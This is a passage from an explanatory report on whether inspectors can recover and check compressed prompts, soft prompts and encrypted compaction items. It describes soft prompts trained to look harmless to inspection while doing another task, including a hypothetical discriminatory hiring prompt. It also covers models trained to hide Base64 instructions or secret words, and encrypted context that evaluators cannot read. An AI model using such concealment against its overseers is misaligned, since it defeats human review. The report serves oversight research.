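The weights give some idea of what the vector contains. Ardoin and colleagues wrote 100 versions of the question "What is the industry this company operates in?" In 85 of them, "industry", "field" or "sector" had the highest weight. Interpreting the vector this way requires the original text, since the weights belong to its tokens. Someone who has only $v$ sees just 4,096 numbers. Ardoin and colleagues acknowledge that such vectors could be used to hide a prompt's intent from human reviewers.

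## Turning a compressed prompt back into words

An inspector who has only a compressed prompt will usually want to expand it into ordinary language. A strong language model can attempt this with broken text or shorthand. Vectors need other methods, such as finding the nearest word to each one, running a decoder trained to rebuild the source, or asking a model trained to describe another model's activations. Most of these methods can produce fluent text that is wrong, so the inspector also needs a way to check the result.

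### Asking a model to expand the text

Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to restore maths prompts that LLMLingua had compressed. When LLMLingua used Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, to compress the prompt, GPT-4 restored all nine steps of a worked solution. When LLMLingua used a version of the much smaller GPT-2 instead, GPT-4 restored only seven steps and made some calculation errors.

These are single examples, and GPT-4 may have worked out some of the steps itself rather than recovering them from the compressed text. The problems come from GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. Jiang and colleagues state that their reader models hadn't seen the test data, but GPT-4 wasn't one of those models.

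The switch to GPT-2 barely lowered the reader model's scores, so a prompt can become harder to restore while remaining almost as useful to that model.

The main danger is that the expanding model fills gaps with whatever usually goes there. If a compressor leaves the fragment "delete account without approval", a model trained on typical company rules would probably expand it to "Do not delete an account without approval". If the sender wrote "Delete any account without approval", the expansion would replace an alarming instruction with a normal one. Filling gaps this way is most likely to hide unusual instructions, which are the ones an inspector most needs to find.

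A better model can't fully solve this problem. If the compressed prompt leaves $n$ bits of the source undetermined, $2^n$ equally likely sources fit it, and even a perfect guesser picks the right one with probability $2^{-n}$. For example, LLMLingua cut "1988" to "8" in the passage about a brewery. A model expanding the prompt might infer from the context that this was a year since 1900, but twelve such years end in 8. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and may use the context better, but they can't determine the year if the context leaves more than one possibility.

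The inspector can ask several models for an expansion and treat any disagreement as a sign of guesswork. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because models with similar training tend to make similar guesses. The inspector can also run the expansion through the same compressor and compare the result with the original compressed prompt. A mismatch suggests an error in the expansion, but a match doesn't prove the expansion is right, because both versions of the rule about deleting accounts could compress to the same fragment.

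### The nearest word to each vector

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to compare each vector $p$ with the embedding $e_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and print the token with the highest dot product:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; e_t \cdot p$$

This gives one token per vector. But doubling $p$ doubles every dot product, so the same token still has the largest one, although the model may respond differently to the longer vector. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same nearest token.

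Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how misleading these readings can be. They chose a text unrelated to a task, then trained a soft prompt to do the task while staying close to the embeddings of that text:

$$\min_p \; \mathcal{L}(p) + \gamma \, \mathrm{dist}(p, e_{\text{text}})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(p)$ is the usual training loss, $\mathrm{dist}$ is the average squared distance between the vectors and the embeddings of the chosen text, and $\gamma$ sets how much that distance matters. The experiments used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts, made up of 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences.

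Averaged over the five tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by 94%, and accuracy was only 1.4% lower than with an unrestricted soft prompt. One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to write down a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews, though its nearest words formed a line of computer code.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with accurate descriptions of the tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.6%, no less than when the prompts had to stay close to irrelevant text. So even a sensible-looking reading of a soft prompt is poor evidence of what the prompt does.

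False readings were also easier to create in larger models. On one task, they reduced accuracy by 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% with the largest. They were harder to create for very short prompts. With only four vectors, less than 60% of the words matched the intended text.

Sometimes a word related to the task appeared in the text. In a soft prompt for rating reviews, the phrase "passive sheep" turned into "terrible sheep", and "terrible" was one of the ratings. An inspector who noticed such an odd word might guess part of the task, but someone hiding a task could train the prompt to match the original wording more closely.

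Khashabi and colleagues describe how a company could rank job applicants with a soft prompt that discriminates against a minority, then reassure its customers by showing them the prompt's harmless nearest words. Their experiments deliberately produced soft prompts with misleading nearest words, so they don't show how often this happens with ordinary soft prompts. But the nearest words of ordinary soft prompts also tend to look irrelevant to the task.

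### Decoders trained to rebuild the source

Some compressors come with a decoder that can rebuild the text. In *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained one such compressor, ICAE, partly on this task. They tested a version that used Llama 7B to compress texts of up to about 500 tokens into 128 vectors.

One measure of reconstruction is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the rebuilt text shares with the original. Another is the percentage of the text that the decoder gets right before its first mistake. Both were close to 100% for texts of up to 300 tokens. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU score was still above 98%, but the median for the second measure was only about 60%. A typical text of that length therefore had few errors, with the first one about 300 tokens in. Results were much worse with 64 or 32 vectors.

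The decoder also relied heavily on the text being ordinary. The table gives results for 512-token texts compressed into 128 vectors.

| Text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Normal text | 99.3 |
| Normal text with each token replaced by the next one in the vocabulary | 3.5 |
| Random tokens | 0.2 |

Passwords and reference numbers are more like random tokens than like prose, so this kind of decoder may get them wrong even when it reproduces the text around them perfectly. As with gist tokens, these errors probably aren't caused by a lack of space in the vectors.

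Ge and colleagues print a scientific abstract next to its reconstruction. "The results prove" became "The experimental evidence proves", a change they compare to the mistakes people make when recalling a text from memory. Other errors in the passage are more serious. For example, one way of learning "behaves similarly to explicit finetuning" in the original, but "behaves like us to the same extent" in the reconstruction.

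Li, Su and Collier (2024), in *500xCompressor*, compressed abstracts of 96 to 480 tokens into 16, four or one. The abstracts dated from after January 2024, by which time the model's training data had ended, so the decoder couldn't have remembered them. The regenerated text scored 12 to 19 points higher than ICAE's on ROUGE-L and 12 to 27 points higher on BLEU, probably because 500xCompressor's keys and values hold more information than ICAE's vectors.

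In one example, 500xCompressor reduced 96 tokens of a mathematics abstract to four. The rebuilt text reads like a normal abstract, but "Kato complexes" has become "Kato modules". Both words appear in the original, so probably only someone who knew the subject would notice.

Another system, described in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026), limits its decoder to tokens from the model's ordinary vocabulary. The output is therefore always text, but it may not match the original prompt.

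All these scores require the original text for comparison. An inspector who has the compressor but not the original can compress similar known texts and count the decoder's mistakes. This gives a typical error rate, but it doesn't show which statement in a particular expansion is wrong. Ordinary gist models have no decoder for rebuilding text, so an inspector would have to train one. When Deng and colleagues did this, they recovered only about three tokens per gist.

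### Translating a soft prompt into an instruction

A soft prompt trained on examples of a task has no source text to rebuild, so an inspector can at best describe what it does. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduces InSPEcT, a method that inserts the soft prompt's internal representations into a second run of the same model. The prompt for that run contains example task descriptions, and the model continues with a new one. InSPEcT often gave accurate descriptions of five classification tasks.

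The method depends heavily on which layer the representations come from and which layer receives them. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) report in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 1,024 possible pairs of layers, most of which produce nonsense. They trained a separate translator instead. They made soft prompts of 20 vectors for 539 language tasks, then trained a copy of the model to produce each task's written instructions from the vectors.

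In a test on new tasks, the original model received the translator's descriptions as ordinary prompts. It had an average ROUGE-L score of about 0.7 with the soft prompts and 0.22 with the translations, or 32% of the soft prompts' score. With InSPEcT's descriptions, it reached 13% of that score.

The 32% figure understates how good the translator is, because the tasks' own written instructions scored only slightly higher than the translations. Even a perfect description would score far below the soft prompt. The vectors probably contain a lot that task instructions leave out, such as the usual length and style of the answers.

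In another respect, the test was easier than inspecting an unknown prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues produced ten translations of each soft prompt and kept the one that worked best on examples of the task. An inspector who doesn't know the task has no such examples and would have to choose a translation some other way.

Some translations were fluent but wrong. One soft prompt sorted film reviews into five ratings from "terrible" to "great". The translator described it as sorting messages into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". Another prompt separated subjective sentences about films from objective ones. The translator got the two labels right but described the texts as Amazon food reviews.

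The translator also learned only from descriptions of tasks, not of how the model does them. If a soft prompt ranked job applicants unfairly, even a correct translation might reveal only that it ranks them. Kongsomjit and colleagues propose training on more detailed descriptions, but they would first need soft prompts whose inner workings they know.

### Asking questions about activations

LatentQA (2024) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The original version answered questions about a model's system prompt, which is close to what an inspector wants to know. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded the training to about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that involved predicting nearby tokens from activations.

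To use an activation oracle, the inspector runs the model under study and copies some activation vectors from one of its layers. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each vector. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each vector $v_i$ to the placeholder's own activation $h_i$, scaled so that both have the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \, \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

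The oracle then writes its answer in ordinary language.

One test resembles reading a compressed prompt. A Llama model had learned to follow hidden instructions in Base64 without revealing them. Base64 encodes text as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to state. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of this kind.

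The oracle was therefore wrong in 41% of cases on the first test and 79% on the second. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it often guesses wrong and that its training doesn't teach it to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that signs of uncertainty in an oracle's activations don't show up in the confidence it writes. The paper also describes reducing invented answers by asking the oracle several times and keeping only answers that agree often enough.

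Oracles can also answer from their own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested LatentQA's method on facts such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B with LatentQA training answered 64% of questions correctly from activations. Without that training, the same model also scored 64% by reading the text. With Ministral 8B, reading the text worked better, 68% to 61%.

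They then trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This worked at least as well as LatentQA on four of the six kinds of fact. The activations evidently contained much of the original text, so LatentQA could have succeeded by recovering the text and answering from facts it had learned in training.

This is a serious criticism for researchers who want to know what a model does with its input, but it is partly good news for an inspector who wants to recover the input. However, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also found that a describing model produces made-up answers when it has information that the model under study lacks. If an inspector asks it for the refund limit in a compressed prompt, it might give a typical limit instead of the one the sender set.

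The describing model also has to match the model under study. Ministral, trained to interpret Llama's activations, scored 0% to 20% on the six kinds of fact, while Llama scored 41% to 84% when interpreting its own activations.

Gist tokens raise a further difficulty because a gist model passes on keys and values from every layer, while activation oracles take activation vectors from a single layer. An inspector could get around this by giving the reader model the gist token and an ordinary message, then collecting activations from the message's tokens, which can attend to the gist. In some LatentQA training examples, the oracle similarly receives only activations from a user's message and has to answer questions about the system prompt before it. An oracle might therefore work on gist tokens, but the prompts in those examples were ordinary text.

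### Checking a description by turning it back into a vector

A newer method tries to build a check into the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026, according to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a written description. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector $\hat h$. They train together to make the two vectors as similar as possible:

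$$\max \; \cos(\hat h, h)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 when their directions are identical. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor should be less likely to produce the right vector. The inspector needs only the activation to run this check, not the source text.

The raw score can look better than it is, since even unrelated activations may point in similar directions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this with

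$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - c}{1 - c}$$

where $c$ is the similarity expected by chance. If chance gives 0.8, for example, a cosine of 0.9 is only halfway to a perfect reconstruction.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the method recovers about 60% to 80% of the activation for three Claude models, the most recent being Claude Opus 4.6. The paper points out that this score compares vectors and doesn't check the claims in the description. The two models could settle on a private convention, such as mentioning a legal document whenever the text is formal, and the reconstructor would then produce a good vector from a false statement. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that the method's inventors also warn that nothing in the training forces the descriptions to be faithful, and it therefore judges each claim in a description separately.

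Several activations can also fit the same description. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore model the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single best guess. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness from ordinary training and limited the growth of invented claims.

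There is some evidence that these descriptions can reveal hidden information. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to hide a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each retrained model and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. An inspector could similarly compare the reader model's activations with and without a compressed prompt, although a prompt with many rules would probably be harder to describe than one word.

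### What the reader model does with the content

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show which parts of the prompt the reader model uses. With 500xCompressor, the same model can rebuild the text or answer questions from the compressed tokens, and its answers don't always match the rebuilt text. In the example where it changed "Kato complexes" to "Kato modules", it still used the correct word, "complexes", when answering a question. Another answer omitted a detail that was in the rebuilt text.

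Reconstruction quality and question-answering scores can also move in different directions. When Li, Su and Collier reduced the number of compressed tokens from four to one, the rebuilt abstracts became noticeably worse, but scores on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, rose slightly from 36.9 to 37.5. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different texts. Tarasov and colleagues found the opposite with vectors that let a model recite a text but not use it to answer questions.

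A rule against deleting accounts could therefore appear word for word in an expansion but have no effect on the reader model, or be missing from the expansion and still affect the model. To find out whether the rule has an effect, an inspector has to test the reader model's behaviour with the compressed prompt in place.

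## Compression that stays readable or can be exactly reversed

An inspector wouldn't need to expand a compressed prompt that was still in plain language or that a program could turn back into the original exactly. Both kinds exist, but they usually compress less than methods that give up readability. How much less is hard to say, because the papers use different tasks and reader models. On GSM8K, for example, LLMLingua reached 20x and the readable method described next reached 3.3x, but LLMLingua started from a prompt three times as long and used a different reader model.

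### Training a model to write shorter prose

*Cmprsr* (2025) classes token dropping as extractive compression, and methods that can use any words as abstractive. Chuang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Compress Prompt in Natural Language Formats*, describe an abstractive compressor called Nano-Capsulator that writes ordinary sentences. They made it by training Vicuna 7B to minimise the product of two quantities:

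$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(e_K, e_C) \times R$$

The first is the mean squared difference between the compressor's internal vectors for the original prompt, $e_K$, and for the shortened one, $e_C$. The second, $R$, measures how much the shortening affects a reader model. A frozen copy of Vicuna 7B reads a question after the original prompt and again after the shortened one, and $R$ is the mean squared difference between its internal vectors in the two cases. Chuang and colleagues call $R$ a reward, but in this form a larger value means a worse result, so it works as a penalty. A program cuts off the shortened prompt at a length limit before computing $R$, so anything the compressor writes past the limit can't lower the penalty. This pushes the compressor to put the useful content first.

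They tested the shortened prompts on three models that were not used in the training, all now long out of date. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the original and shortened prompts.

| Text | Tokens | Claude 2 | PaLM | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, common sense | 831 → 154 (5.4x) | 76.6 → 74.6 | 73.7 → 75.5 | 60.4 → 58.8 |
| Worked examples, GSM8K | 751 → 231 (3.3x) | 85.6 → 84.9 | 62.8 → 59.5 | 34.4 → 31.9 |
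| Short passages | 378 → 96 (4.0x) | 59.4 → 58.2 | 72.7 → 72.2 | 57.3 → 57.1 |
| Trivia documents | 916 → 423 (2.2x) | 95.0 → 92.3 | 78.9 → 78.8 | 86.0 → 88.8 |

Scores fell in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than 3.3 points. Claude 2 scored only 52.7 on GSM8K without examples, so the shortened examples kept nearly all their value. The reported cost savings are less reliable. Chuang and colleagues report an 80.1% saving for the trivia documents, but the shortened documents still had 46% of the tokens, so the two figures can't both come from the same prompts.

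The output is easy to read but leaves things out. One worked example starts with nine computers in a server room and adds five a day from Monday to Thursday. The shortened version states that "20 more computers were installed", which is correct but doesn't show where the 20 came from. In a passage from a ghost story, the narrator thinks the cellars are safe because the only way in is a heavy oak door and he always carries the key. The shortened version keeps his conclusion but drops the door and the key, and nothing in it suggests that the original gave a reason.

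### Replacing repeated phrases with symbols

*Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens* (Harvill, Fan and colleagues, 2025) avoids such losses by removing only repetition. The method finds token sequences that occur several times, replaces each with a new symbol called a meta-token, and puts a dictionary of the symbols at the start of the prompt. The same symbol can stand for different sequences in different prompts.

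Suppose a prompt contains three rules: "Do not refund without written approval. Do not delete without written approval. Do not export without written approval." Counting each word as one token and ignoring punctuation, the three occurrences of "without written approval" take up nine tokens. Replacing each occurrence with M1 reduces that to three tokens, but the dictionary entry adds four (M1 and the three words it stands for), for a total of seven.

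In general, a sequence of $N$ tokens that occurs $K$ times takes $NK$ tokens before compression and $1 + N + K$ after. The saving is

$$NK - (1 + N + K) = (N-1)(K-1) - 2,$$

so replacement pays only if $(N-1)(K-1)$ is greater than 2. "Do not" has two tokens and occurs three times, which gives exactly 2, and replacing it would save nothing. With a fourth rule it would save one token. A three-token sequence has to occur at least three times, and a sequence of four or more tokens at least twice. The paper lists slightly stricter thresholds, but they don't match its own formula. The markers around the dictionary also take a few tokens, which would cancel the saving in a prompt as short as this one.

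Every "not" is still in the prompt, and a program can restore the full text from the dictionary. But the savings are modest. Harvill and colleagues shortened prompts by 27% on one task and 18% on another, which are compression ratios of about 1.4x and 1.2x. They report that this cuts computation by 47% and 33%, but those figures apply only to comparing pairs of tokens in attention. The rest of the computation falls by 27% and 18%.

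The 27% comes from questions about tree diagrams written as text, where the number of spaces before each item shows its place in the tree. A small model with 500 million parameters, trained on such questions, correctly listed all the items directly below a given one 99.8% of the time with the full text, 98.3% with meta-tokens, and 36.6% with LLMLingua-2, which also cut the text by 27%. The comparison favours meta-tokens because the model had trained on them and not on text with dropped tokens, but training on such text would still not let it list an item that LLMLingua-2 had deleted.

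The 18% figure comes from predicting the next line of a program. The largest model tested, StarCoder2 15B, wrote exactly the right line 36.9% of the time with the full code and 32.9% with meta-tokens. With LLMLingua-2, it was right only 0.3% of the time, even though just 8.7% of the tokens had been removed. The meta-token text keeps all the original information, so the four-point loss must come from the model's difficulty in reading it. Harvill and colleagues expect larger models to close the gap. In the StarCoder2 family, the relative loss did shrink from 24% to 11% as the models grew. In the Qwen family, it fell from 54% for the smallest model to 17% for the middle one, then rose to 28% for the largest.

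### Dictionaries without retraining

Meta-tokens require a retrained reader model, which rules out most commercial ones. Rodrigues de Campos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Prompt Compression via Dictionary-Encoding and In-Context Learning*, instead use placeholders made of ordinary characters, such as `<M1>`, and put the dictionary in the system prompt. A placeholder like this takes several tokens, which raises the break-even point. If it takes $m$ tokens, replacing a sequence saves tokens only if

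$$N > m\,\frac{K+1}{K-1}.$$

With $m = 4$, a sequence that occurs three times must have at least nine tokens, while one that occurs a hundred times needs only five.

The method therefore suits highly repetitive text. On computer system logs, it removed up to 80% of the tokens, a compression ratio of 5x. To check whether a model could read the result, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out the original logs. It was exactly right more than 99% of the time when the placeholders stood for known log templates. When the program chose the sequences itself, the average similarity to the original was about 0.91, or roughly nine wrong characters in every hundred. The researchers point out that a model can understand a text and still make mistakes when copying it out. But a model can also replace the symbols correctly and then analyse the logs badly, so the test is only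 indirect evidence for their claim that analysis is unaffected. An inspector doesn't need the model to recover the original logs, because a short program can do the replacement without errors.

Reversing the compression requires the dictionary, and some systems keep it out of the prompt. *CompactPrompt* (Choi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a system built at the bank BNY, replaces common phrases with codes such as "ABC1" and stores their meanings in a separate dictionary. Only some of its tests add the dictionary to the prompt. When it is left out, an inspector who has only the prompt can't look up the codes.

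The codes alone shortened prompts by 1.12x to 1.44x. The paper's main result of 2.1x to 2.35x also depends on deleting words, which a table cannot restore. In the paper's own example, a request to report "total revenue and net income" becomes "total revenue income", and net income is a different figure from income. The accuracy results are also hard to trust. In the main text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains six points on one set of financial questions, but in the appendix it falls from 40% to 38%.

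### StateGate: moving rules out of the prompt

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shortens long instructions for agents in four steps. It removes repetition, replaces details about particular devices with general statements, moves reference material elsewhere, and turns rules into checks that an outside program runs. For example, a rule that an agent must examine every file becomes a program that counts the agent's reports and won't start the next stage until there are enough.

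A rule moves from the prompt into an automated check only if it meets four conditions. A program must be able to decide whether the agent has followed it, there must be lasting evidence such as a file, the rule must apply where one stage ends and another begins, and the check must cover the rule's whole meaning. The prompt remains readable, but an inspector also has to read the checks to know everything the agent must do.

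Huang and colleagues assign each removed statement to one step, so the reductions from the four steps add up to the total:

$$\rho = \rho_1 + \rho_2 + \rho_3 + \rho_4$$

If four steps remove 30, 20, 50 and 40 lines from a 200-line prompt, they cut 15%, 10%, 25% and 20% of the original, or 70% in total. The paper concludes from this that the reduction is "absolutely safe and traceable".

The claim that it's traceable is partly justified. A record of which step removed each line would help an inspector, but the sum would be correct whatever the steps removed. The paper also assumes that each statement fits only one step. The second copy of a repeated rule is both a repetition and a rule that a program could check, so the order of the steps determines which one removes it.

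This argument does not show that the reduction is safe, because the formula counts lines and does not measure what the agent does without them. Replacing specific details with general statements also loses information. If "check port 8443 on the office router" becomes "check the management port", nobody can recover the port number from the new version.

A second proof is meant to show that agents always comply with the outside checks. It gives the probability of completing $m$ required steps as $(1-\delta)^m$, where $\delta$ is the chance that a single check fails. This probability is 1 only if checks never fail. With 20 steps and a 1% failure rate, it's 82%. The checks also can't make an agent succeed, because if the agent keeps failing one, the program stops the task and reports a failure.

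The experiment was one security audit with one hidden vulnerability, which StateGate found and three other set-ups missed. One of those set-ups produced 25,232 files of readable code but analysed only 19, while StateGate produced 178 and analysed them all. This is some evidence that outside checks stop agents from skipping work, but it isn't evidence about compression, because the paper doesn't report how much shorter the prompt became or test the original prompt with the same checks. Huang and colleagues leave testing the steps separately to a later version.

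### Readable summaries that change decisions

A summary can be easy to read and still mislead the reader. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries of financial documents mislead models. They had a model, usually GPT-5.4 mini, reduce each of 300 quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts from large American companies to 20 bullet points. This left about 4% of the tokens, a ratio of roughly 25x.

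Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full document or the summary and gave probabilities that the text pointed to a fall, little change or a rise in the share price over the next quarter. Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and counted a changed decision whenever the most likely outcome differed between the full document and the summary. If the full text gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the summary gives 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35, the decision changes from a rise to little change. A model's answer sometimes changes when it reads the same text twice, so the table also shows how often that happened.

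| What the models read | Changed decisions, filings | Changed decisions, calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary that keeps context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| LongLLMLingua | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| LLMLingua | 49.8% | 59.7% |

This is a fair test of whether readability hurts performance, because the documents, the models making the decisions and the compressed length were all nearly the same. At this length it did not, since the readable summaries did much better than token dropping. Part of the difference may come from the compressors, because LLMLingua and LongLLMLingua scored tokens with a model of only 8 billion parameters. LLMLingua's scores on GSM8K also collapsed at about this compression ratio. The result might differ against a stronger unreadable method, as in the memory test by Zhu and colleagues, where BabelTele did slightly better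 than readable summaries.

To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues split each document into single facts and labelled them as headlines, context or boilerplate. Context meant the caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts that affect how a reader should interpret a headline. In the filings, context made up 25% of the facts in the full text but only 9% in the summaries. Summaries of calls lost less context.

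The researchers then took the summaries that had changed a decision and added the missing context back. For filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. For calls, adding the missing context restored 33%, compared with 19% to 27% for the other facts. Missing context therefore explains some of the changes, but most decisions stayed changed after it was added back.

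Asking the compressor to keep context lowered the rate of changed decisions by about ten percentage points for filings. The improvement for calls was small enough to be chance. The new instructions also told the compressor that another model would make an investment judgment from the summary, and that the summary should lead to the same judgment as the full text. Some of the improvement may come from this advance knowledge of the task, which a general-purpose compressor wouldn't have.

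Summaries of the same document by two different models also led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore had an agent compare two summaries, check their disagreements against the source and pick the better one. This lowered the rate of changed decisions to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls, but the difference from a single summary that kept context was within the margin of error.

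A changed decision isn't always a worse one, because the study compared it with the model's decision from the full text, not with what the share price did. The study didn't test human analysts, but one of its examples would probably mislead a person too, since the summary is clear and plausible and gives no sign that anything is missing. On an earnings call, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin described a missile-defence project called Golden Dome as an opportunity they couldn't yet put a figure on, and warned that older programmes might still cause losses. The summary listed Golden Dome as part of "the main new upside" and left out the warning. Gemini predicted a rise in the share price from that summary and little change from the full text.

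## Compressed context passed between models in practice

AI companies already compress the context of long-running agents as a routine service, usually called compaction. An agent that works for hours fills its input window with messages, commands and results, so the provider replaces the older material with something shorter. Usually the model that did the earlier work also reads the compressed context, but agents can also pass context to other agents, which may run on a different model.

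### OpenAI's compaction item

OpenAI offers compaction through its Responses API, the interface that developers' programs use to reach its models. A developer can set a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI's server compacts any conversation that grows past it. The developer can also send a whole conversation to a separate compaction service and get a shorter version back.

Both routes return an encrypted item. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer's program can only store the item and send it back with the next request. OpenAI's server then decrypts it, and the model continues from the contents.

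Some of the conversation stays readable. OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the reference page for the separate service, describes the output as all the user messages followed by a single compaction item. A developer in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes earlier documentation, which also says the item replaces the model's messages, its tool calls (requests to run outside programs), the results of those calls, and its reasoning.

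Keeping the user messages word for word would have preserved the rule against deleting emails, which some summaries dropped in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. But a rule that the agent read in a company document would arrive as a tool result, and would survive only if the encrypted item preserved it.

A developer who saved the original conversation can read nearly everything that went into the encrypted item. The main exception is the model's reasoning, which OpenAI already returns in encrypted form. But the developer can't see what the compactor kept, so they can't compare it with the original to find a missing rule. In a single informal test, one user in the forum thread asked the model about information that was now only in the encrypted item and got fully correct answers. Another user recommended compacting only the oldest part of a conversation, because developers can't observe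 how well the service works.

OpenAI must hold the decryption key, since its servers have to decrypt the item before the model can use it. Some customers have an agreement under which OpenAI doesn't store their data. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains that the company keeps these customers' decryption keys but not their data. That explanation is about encrypted reasoning, but compaction probably works the same way, because OpenAI describes it as compatible with these agreements.

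### Whether the item contains text or vectors

Encryption makes any content look random, so a developer would see the same kind of string whether the item contained an English summary, dense shorthand or learned vectors. The guide and the reference page don't specify which it contains, and the other evidence is indirect.

The best hint that the item contains vectors is in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, where OpenAI says the item preserves "the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Researchers often use "latent" to describe the vectors inside a model, but the word can also describe unstated understanding, which a text summary could preserve reasonably well.

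Other details also suggest that the compaction item contains text. OpenAI calls the item "the summary" in a newer version of its guide, in the instructions for triggering compaction by hand. The word doesn't appear in the older version. The reference page also has an example in which compaction takes in 139 tokens and produces 438, of which 64 are reasoning. The other 374 are what one would expect if a model had written a summary. If these numbers are real, compaction made this short conversation longer, but they may be invented for illustration.

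gu-log's *Reverse-Engineering Codex* (2026) describes an outside test by the developer Kangwook Lee. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and for some models it compacts conversations on the user's own computer, with published instructions for writing a summary. Lee got OpenAI's server to reveal what appeared to be its hidden instructions, and they nearly matched the published ones. gu-log argues that a model is unlikely to invent such a close match. But the published instructions are on the public web, so the model might have learned them in training and recited them. Results also varied between runs, and Lee didn't test whether the item contains anything besides a summary.

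At least part of the item is probably ordinary data. If a developer adds a tool during a conversation, automatic compaction saves the tool's definition in the item, and the model can still call the tool after several rounds of compaction. A request that names an unavailable tool returns an error, so the server must be able to look up exact tool names.

The item's length could help show whether it contains text. When OpenAI stores no data, the item must contain everything the model will get from it. At roughly four characters per token, a 374-token summary takes about 1,500 bytes. One vector as wide as GPT-3's embeddings takes 24,576 bytes at 16 bits per number, and the keys and values of a single token take far more. An item of two or three kilobytes would therefore almost certainly contain text. A much longer one would be harder to interpret, because it might also include reasoning or tool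 definitions.

On this evidence, the item seems more likely to contain encrypted text than vectors. OpenAI could decrypt a text summary for an inspector to read, but decrypting vectors would only produce a list of numbers, and the inspector would need one of the unreliable methods for turning vectors into words.

### Summaries from Anthropic and other software

According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, Claude summarises the conversation when it approaches a set length, the API puts the summary in a "compaction block", and Claude continues from there. The API then drops every message before the block, according to *Compaction* from AWS, which also hosts Claude models. Anthropic's compaction service is still in beta.

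OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ in what they keep as well as in what they encrypt. OpenAI's separate service keeps an early user message in the context word for word, whereas Anthropic's keeps a rule from that message only if Claude includes it in the summary.

One model can write a summary for another to read. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a gateway, a program that passes requests between Anthropic's coding agent and models from various companies. For providers that don't handle Anthropic's compaction requests, the gateway asks a separate model to write the summary, places it at the start of the context, and returns a compaction block like Anthropic's. This works because the summary is in ordinary language, which any of these models can read.

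Codex originally used readable summaries as well. A user typed a command, the model summarised the conversation, and the summary became the start of the new context. 60ke's walkthrough of the source code, *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, describes a local version that still works this way. That version prompts the model to write a handoff summary for another language model that will resume the task, although the next model may be the same one. It keeps at most 20,000 tokens of user messages with the summary, so some of the user's instructions may be lost in a very long session. Codex also shows users a warning that repeated compaction can reduce accuracy.

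People who test models for safety can run into the same limits. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's own compaction services. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes the output as a "provider-specific representation" that preserves meaning. An evaluator who chooses this option with an OpenAI model cannot read part of the agent's context.

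*Session Compaction*, benbrandt's proposal for a shared protocol between coding agents and code editors, is meant to make compaction easier to follow. Agents would report when compaction starts and finishes, and could optionally show users the summary they kept.

### Encrypted instructions between agents

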